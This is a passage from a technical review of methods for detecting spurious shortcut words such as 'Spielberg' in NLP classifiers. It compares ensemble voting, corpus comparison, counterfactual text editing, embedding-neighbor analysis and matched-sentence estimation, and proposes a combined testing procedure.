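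An entire committee could share an error because all its models receive the same text and are scored by the same method. If the method gives higher scores to tokens with large embedding values, or to tokens in a certain position, it can put the same irrelevant token on every list. Training the models independently doesn't prevent this, because the error comes from the scoring method. Fine-tuned copies of BERT also start from the same embeddings.

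There is some evidence of this in text. In one of their experiments with random labels, Kamp and colleagues used sequences in which each punctuation mark appeared only once. No mark carried any information, so each should have ranked first equally often. With plain gradients on ModernBERT, the distribution of top tokens pooled across ten seeds was 0.56 away from even, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pooling would have canceled much of this unevenness if each seed had favored a different mark. With integrated gradients, the distance was 0.18.

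Clark and colleagues' result may not carry over fully to a vote on words. They used one kind of convolutional network, ignored the sign of the scores, and did not test methods such as LIME that remove parts of the input. A network trained on the evenly distributed watermark may also have used it legitimately, to work out the picture underneath. Still, a vote needs a control for this error, namely a token that stands out as much as the shortcut but does not predict the label.

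### Combining predictions instead of attributions

A committee can also vote on the label. In the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) examined when this reduces reliance on a shortcut. The task was to recognize handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. In training, each digit had its own set of backgrounds, so the background alone was enough to identify the digit. The main test used the same backgrounds but mostly paired them with different digits than in training.

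The number of backgrounds per digit determined how easy the shortcut was to learn. With eight per digit, a single small network got 71.3% of the test images right, and averaging the predictions of eight networks raised this to 88.4%. The share of predictions that matched the background's digit fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. (Accuracy and this share add up to more than 100% for the committee, so some digits must have kept their own backgrounds. Even a perfect reader of digits would therefore match the background some of the time.)

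With one or two backgrounds per digit, nearly all predictions followed the background, and averaging didn't help. With four, averaging raised accuracy only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With 32 or more, a single network already had over 91% accuracy. The committee therefore helped most when its members had only partly learned the shortcut and made different mistakes.

The benefit also depended on the loss function used in training. The largest gain was 5.3 points with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and 17.1 points with squared error. In another comparison, one larger network did 25 points better than two smaller ones with about the same total number of parameters.

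Hidayat combined predictions, not attributions, so the thesis doesn't test CoBA's kind of vote. The improvement may have come only from averaging out the networks' different errors, so it doesn't show that any one network relied less on the background. But the ensemble failed when every member followed the background, and a vote on words would probably fail in the same situation.

### The missing experiment

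To test the voting rule directly, researchers could plant two shortcuts in the same dataset, one that every model learns and one that only a few learn, and apply the vote to both. They should also plant a harmless token that is equally unusual and equally frequent but appears with both labels.

In the actor-name experiment, when each name appeared in 1% of the training reviews, all four GPT-2 models learned the shortcut almost completely and correctly classified at most 7% of negative reviews that mentioned the "positive" actor. When each name appeared in only 0.1%, the name lowered accuracy by about 15 points in two of the models and by less than one point in the other two. Those models had different actors, so the names may explain part of the variation. A new experiment should therefore swap the tokens between roles and measure each model's reliance separately, by inserting the token into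 texts with the opposite label.

Suppose one shortcut affects all five models on a committee and the other affects only one. If a model relies on a token, assume that the token has a 95% chance of appearing on that model's list. If the model doesn't rely on it, the chance is 5% with a good attribution method and 30% with one that favors unusual tokens. With independent votes and a threshold of three, the results would be:

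| Planted token | 5% false alarms: principal | 5% false alarms: spurious | 30% false alarms: principal | 30% false alarms: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut that all five models use | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Shortcut that one model uses | 1% | 95% | 34% | 65% |
| Harmless token that no model uses | 0.1% | 23% | 16% | 67% |

With the good method, the vote labels the rare shortcut spurious but almost always misses the shared one. With the poor method, it labels the harmless token spurious about as often as the rare shortcut, so the label no longer distinguishes them. These probabilities are invented, and the experiment would measure the real ones. It could also vary how many models learn a shortcut, from one to five, to show where the vote stops working.

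As of late 2026, no study seems to have planted shortcuts in the data and then tested whether a majority vote among networks finds them. Bastings et al. and Eshuijs et al. planted shortcuts but explained one model at a time, while Jin et al. held a vote but planted no shortcuts.

The closest work is on images. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Bykov, Höhne and colleagues drew many versions of a network from a probability distribution over its weights and computed an attribution for each. Their "intersection" map keeps what the versions have in common, and their "union" map also includes features that only some of them use. A shared shortcut would remain in the intersection, just as it wins a majority vote. They also sorted the attributions into clusters, each representing a different way of reaching the prediction, and found seven for a picture of trousers. Clustering would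 show features that only a minority of networks use without labelling them spurious, but someone would still have to decide which clusters rely on a shortcut.

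## Tests that separate a shared shortcut from a genuine word

We need evidence from outside a group of models to decide whether the group relies on a shortcut. A majority vote can't separate "Spielberg" from "enjoyable" if all the models rely on both words. We could tell the words apart using a different dataset, an edited review, a model that has never seen the labels, or a person who understands film reviews.

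### Comparing two corpora

"Great" is praise for a film or a restaurant, but "Spielberg" helps only with films. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, built a three-step test on this difference. (This is Tianlu Wang, not the Zhao Wang of Wang and Culotta.)

They first score every word in a corpus. The score starts from the attention a word receives in BERT's final layer, multiplied by the probability of the predicted label, with a minus sign if that label is negative. They average this over the corpus, normalize it and take the logarithm, $I'_t$. Rare words can score highly by accident, so they subtract a penalty that shrinks as the word's count $c_t$ grows:

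$$\hat I_t = I'_t - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1+c_t)} .$$

(They don't explain what happens to words with a negative average, which has no logarithm.)

Next, they run the same classifier on texts from another domain, rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtract one from the other:

$$D_t = \tilde I_t^{A} - \tilde I_t^{B} .$$

In an invented example, "Spielberg" scores 0.90 on film reviews and 0.30 on restaurant reviews, a difference of 0.60, while "great" scores 0.95 and 0.93. The words with the largest differences are the suspected shortcuts.

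A genuine word that belongs to one domain, such as "delicious", also has a large difference. The last step therefore replaces each suspect with related words and keeps it on the list only if the classifier's accuracy changes enough. In one illustration, a reviewer calls Spielberg a great storyteller but dislikes his latest film. The classifier labels the review positive, but it switches to negative if the name is changed to Lee or Scott. In a real kitchen review that made a complaint, changing "bread" to "loaf" switched the prediction from negative to positive.

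Three crowd workers judged whether each suspect determines the sentiment of sample sentences, and a suspect that doesn't counts as a shortcut. The table gives the share of shortcuts among the top 50 words after each step:

| Corpus | Importance scores only | After comparing corpora | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

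On SST-2, the second corpus hardly helped, and nearly all of the improvement came from replacing words. People confirmed shortcuts such as "sitcom" and "seal" on SST-2, "patio" and "burgers" on Yelp, and "Pyrex" and "Cuisinart" in the kitchen reviews. Some are debatable, such as "recycled" on the SST-2 list, which is usually a complaint about a film.

These percentages don't show how many shortcuts the method missed, but one experiment does, because the researchers knew which words to look for. They used biographies of surgeons and physicians from a dataset with few female surgeons and few male physicians, which encourages a classifier to rely on gender. Of 12 gendered words such as "she" and "mr.", the method ranked six among its top ten suspected shortcuts and nine among its top 50.

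The comparison fails when both corpora contain the same shortcut. *UNMASK* objects that the method assumes at least one corpus lacks the pattern, and such a corpus is rarely available when the bias comes from shared instructions to annotators. For example, negation goes with contradiction in both SNLI and MNLI, so "not" would be important in both and the method would classify it as genuine. IMDB and SST-2 would be a similarly poor pair for testing "Spielberg".

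Replacing words doesn't need a second corpus, but it has a similar weakness. If the classifier has also learned to treat "Scott" as praise, swapping one name for the other doesn't change its prediction, and the test misses both shortcuts.

### Measuring errors on new data

Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, object that even a word like "good" can mislead a classifier, as in "not good". They therefore look for patterns that work on data like the training data but are associated with errors on other data, rather than asking whether a word is genuine.

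To find a pattern, they rank a text's words by integrated gradients and mask them one at a time, least important first, until the predicted label flips. The pattern consists of the words left just before the flip and the label the model gave them. For example, one text reduces to "don't like", which the model labels negative.

They then collect the set $E$ of texts from a new dataset $D$ that contain those words. Two measures describe how the model $f$ treats them:

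$$g = 100\cdot\frac{|\{x\in E : f(x)=l\}|}{|E|}, \qquad \Delta = F_1(E) - F_1(D).$$

The first is the percentage of these texts that get the pattern's label $l$. The second is how much worse the model does on them than on the new dataset as a whole. A pattern counts as a shortcut if $g$ is above 50, if more than 70% of the model's predictions of $l$ for texts with the pattern in the original data are correct, and if $F_1$ is more than five points lower on $E$ than on $D$.

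Haraguchi and colleagues applied this to two RoBERTa models. One was an inference model trained on MNLI, which they tested on ANLI, a dataset designed to be difficult for such models. The other classified the sentiment of tweets, and they tested it on Amazon reviews. Some of the patterns they found were:

| Pattern | New texts given this label | Correct on original data | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
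| "never" → contradiction | 80.3% | 99.3% | −9.0 |
| "soon" → neutral | 64.1% | 100.0% | −6.5 |
| "not" → contradiction | 55.0% | 94.5% | −55.6 |
| "worst" → negative | 97.5% | 81.7% | −25.4 |
| "Excellent" → positive | 96.2% | 100.0% | −7.2 |

The test found the known negation shortcut and also "soon", which seems to be a new discovery. But almost all the sentiment patterns contained words such as "worst" and "Excellent", which are genuine by any ordinary definition. The Amazon data has a neutral category, and many neutral reviews mix praise with complaints. The model tends to pick up one and ignore the other.

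This helps predict where a classifier will fail, but it doesn't separate a shortcut like "Spielberg" from a genuine word like "enjoyable". The fall in F1 also doesn't show that the word caused the errors, because texts containing it may be harder for other reasons. Haraguchi and colleagues consider only patterns that occur in at least 100 of the new texts, which rules out most names.

### Editing the text and watching the prediction

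Editing a text can show whether a word causes a classifier's prediction. If the classifier responds to the text's meaning, removing a word while keeping that meaning should hardly change the prediction.

*UNMASK* automates such edits. GPT-4o reads texts without their labels and suggests superficial patterns, each written as a line of Python code that can be run on any text. One pattern, for example, checks whether the hypothesis contains a word such as "never", "no" or "not". GPT-4o suggested 625 patterns for MNLI, and 172 remained after faulty code was repaired and duplicates were merged. The program then kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data, scored them by the strength of the association and how common the pattern was, and selected the top ten.

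The next stage tests the classifier itself. GPT-4o rewrites texts so that the rule no longer applies but the correct label stays the same. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges the label without being told what it should be. For $n$ accepted edits, the effect on the probability $p$ of the associated label $y$ is

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[p(y\mid x_j^{\text{edited}}) - p(y\mid x_j)\bigr].$$

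The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. Removing negation words lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points.

The true effect of negation may be larger. In the example that *UNMASK* prints, the original hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the edited version is that they "cannot" use it. The edited sentence is still negated, but the program counts the negation as removed because the rule's word list contains "can't" and not "cannot".

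A pattern may also matter even if it fails the test. The strongest association in MNLI was between contradiction and a premise with "always", "all" or "every" followed by a hypothesis with "never", "none" or "no". Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation. The drop wasn't statistically significant, but only 27 distinct texts had usable edits, too few to reliably detect an effect of that size.

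The result was more puzzling on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled toxic or harmless. All ten selected patterns affected both BERT and RoBERTa. Editing out religious terms lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points. That looks like a shortcut, since naming a religion isn't toxic. But the largest effect, 67 points, came from editing out insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are good evidence that a comment is toxic.

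The edits show that BERT relies on these insults, but the judgment that they are spurious comes from GPT-4o's original suggestion. A human reviewer found that 49 of 50 sampled comments were still toxic after editing. If that holds for the edited comments generally, BERT is poor at recognizing hostility without insults, but that doesn't make "idiot" irrelevant to the label.

The 43 points for religious terms may be too high, because GPT-4o normally removed all the selected patterns in a comment at once. If a comment contained both a religious term and an insult, the edit removed both. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still affected BERT.

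The rules also helped improve the classifiers. The researchers used them to sort training texts into groups with and without a pattern, then retrained BERT's final layer on balanced groups. On CivilComments, which was divided into 16 groups by label and the identity mentioned, BERT's accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study that used human-labeled groups had reached 70.1%. On HANS, an inference test in which word overlap is often misleading and guessing gives 50%, the best retraining method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. One full run of discovery and editing on MNLI cost less than ten dollars.

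### How fine-tuning moves a word

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) use a pretrained model as a reference point because it was trained on text about Spielberg but not on the sentiment labels. They give RoBERTa one word at a time, average its last-layer outputs, and find the words with the most similar representations. They do this before and after fine-tuning and compare the two sets of neighbors.

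To test the idea, they filtered Amazon reviews so that "book" appeared only in positive reviews and "movie" only in negative ones. The neighbors of "movie" included "film" and "music" before fine-tuning, and "flawed" and "disappointing" afterwards. The classifier had learned the shortcut well, with 95.7% accuracy on reviews with the same coincidence but only 53.3% on ordinary reviews containing either word.

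They measure the change with a score based on the word's $K = 100$ nearest neighbors:

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl|f^*(N_i^{\text{before}}) - f^*(N_i^{\text{after}})\bigr| .$$

Here $f^*$ is the probability that a reference classifier gives to one of the two labels. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on ordinary ones, apparently in percentage points. "Film", which had no planted association, scored 0.03 both times.

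Natural shortcuts show the same movement. In SST-2, "Spielberg" is 92% associated with the positive label. Fine-tuning changed its neighbors from similar-looking names such as "spiegel" and "goldberg" to words such as "exquisite" and "remarkable". In a set of toxic and harmless comments, "Canada" moved from a group of countries to a group of insults.

Human evaluators judged 53% of the 50 highest-scoring words from SST-2 to be shortcuts, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues' method, which also needs a second corpus. But the two studies used different networks and separate evaluations, so the difference may not be entirely due to the method.

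Almost half of the top words were still false alarms. A genuine word can also move during fine-tuning if its meaning in reviews differs from its usual one. "Refreshing" might start close to words about drinks and end up close to words of praise. The reference classifier is another source of error. In the planted experiment, it was trained on unfiltered data. No such classifier exists for natural shortcuts, so Chew and colleagues used the classifier they suspected of relying on shortcuts.

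They also acknowledge that the method can't address associations from pretraining. If the pretrained RoBERTa already places "Spielberg" near words of praise, fine-tuning doesn't need to move the name, so the name's score stays low. All the models on a committee could share such an association.

### Matched sentences and human labels

Wang and Culotta look for natural experiments in the data. For each sentence $s$ that contains a word $w$, they find the sentence $s^*$ without it whose surrounding words are most similar, according to BERT. With labels of 1 for positive and −1 for negative, the estimated effect of the word is

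$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \ni w}\bigl(y_s - y_{s^*}\bigr).$$

The pair with "refreshing" and "rare" contributes 1 − (−1) = 2, and the pair with "spielberg" and "kevin" contributes 1 − 1 = 0.

This works only if the matches are close. If 92% of the sentences with Spielberg's name are positive, their average label is 0.84. If the matches were no better than random sentences from a balanced dataset, their average label would be 0, and the name would seem to have an effect of 0.84 even if it had none.

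Wang and Culotta therefore use more than $\tau_w$. They trained a logistic regression on 264 words from the film reviews, which people had labelled as spurious (90) or genuine (174), to predict the label from $\tau_w$, the closeness of the matches and other features. Close matches were a strong sign of a genuine word.

The regression separated spurious words from genuine ones with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.82 on four datasets. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.74 when it was trained on words from another dataset for the same task, so people don't have to label words again for every dataset. Many of the mistakes involved words that appeared in too few sentences for good matches. In the toxic comments, for example, the regression wrongly classified "parasites" as spurious.

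They also removed the most suspicious words from a film-review classifier. Its AUROC rose by up to 20 points on sentences where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as negative ones containing "Spielberg", and fell by about 20 points on sentences where the shortcut helps. The latter are more common, so overall performance declined, as expected when a classifier loses a shortcut.

### What each test needs and gets wrong

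| Test | What it needs | Shortcuts it can miss | Genuine words it can flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing corpora and replacing words | Texts from another domain and lists of related words | Those common to both corpora, if related words share the association | Words with poor substitutes |
| Errors on new data | Labeled texts from another source | Rare ones, and those that still work there | Words that aren't enough on their own, such as "worst" |
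| Edited texts | Language models to suggest patterns, edit texts and check labels | Those that no one suggests or a rule can't express | Words a model relies on too much, such as "idiot" |
| Neighbors before and after fine-tuning | The original pretrained model | Those learned in pretraining | Words with a special meaning in the task |
| Matched sentences | A few hundred words sorted by people | Those without close matches | Rare words, such as "parasites" |

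Editing a text can measure whether a model's prediction depends on a word. An annotator or a language model still has to judge whether the correct label for the task should depend on that word, and much of the difficulty comes from mixing up these two questions.

### A combined procedure for one word

A committee can narrow down which words to test. The following procedure combines a majority vote with steps from the papers above. Nobody seems to have evaluated the full procedure, and the numbers are invented.

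1. Train five classifiers on film reviews and collect each one's top five words for every review. "Spielberg" gets at least three votes in 70 of the 100 reviews that mention him. CoBA would call the name principal in those 70 reviews. Here the votes only put it near the top of a list of words to test.
2. Take 200 negative reviews that name another director and insert Spielberg's name instead. The probability of a positive label rises by 12 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. As a control, insert a director who appears equally often in positive and negative training reviews. The probability rises by no more than one point, so all five models rely on Spielberg's name in particular.
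3. Show two people some of these reviews with either name and ask for the verdict. They give the same answer for both versions, so the name doesn't bear on the label. Together with the second step, this makes "Spielberg" a shared shortcut, despite its majority.
4. Collect negative reviews from another website to see how much harm the shortcut does. The models misclassify 30 of 100 reviews that mention Spielberg and 12 of 100 that mention other directors.
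5. Add "Spielberg" to CoBA's hand-written list of spurious words, rewrite the training reviews, retrain the models and repeat the second step. If his name still raises the probability by more than the control name does, the rewriting hasn't removed the shortcut.

The same steps would identify "enjoyable" as a genuine word, because replacing it with "forgettable" would change both the models' predictions and the readers' verdicts.

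The control in the second step also catches false alarms from the attribution method. If Spielberg's name had no more effect than the control name, the votes may have come from a method that gives high scores to any unusual name. The same check works for a word with a single vote, such as "Nancy", when applied to the model that listed it.

Testing the models first saves human effort, because a computer can make the edits for names on its own. If the committee nominates 300 words and the models rely on 100 of them, people need to judge only those 100. A few examples of each word may be enough. When Wang and colleagues showed annotators all the sentences containing a word instead of just five of them, the judgment stayed the same for 84% of the 25 words they checked.

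The vote can still miss shortcuts. A word that isn't in any model's top five doesn't get tested, and neither does a pattern such as the overlap between a premise and a hypothesis. One could add such patterns to the list as rules, as *UNMASK* does, and test them with edits too.
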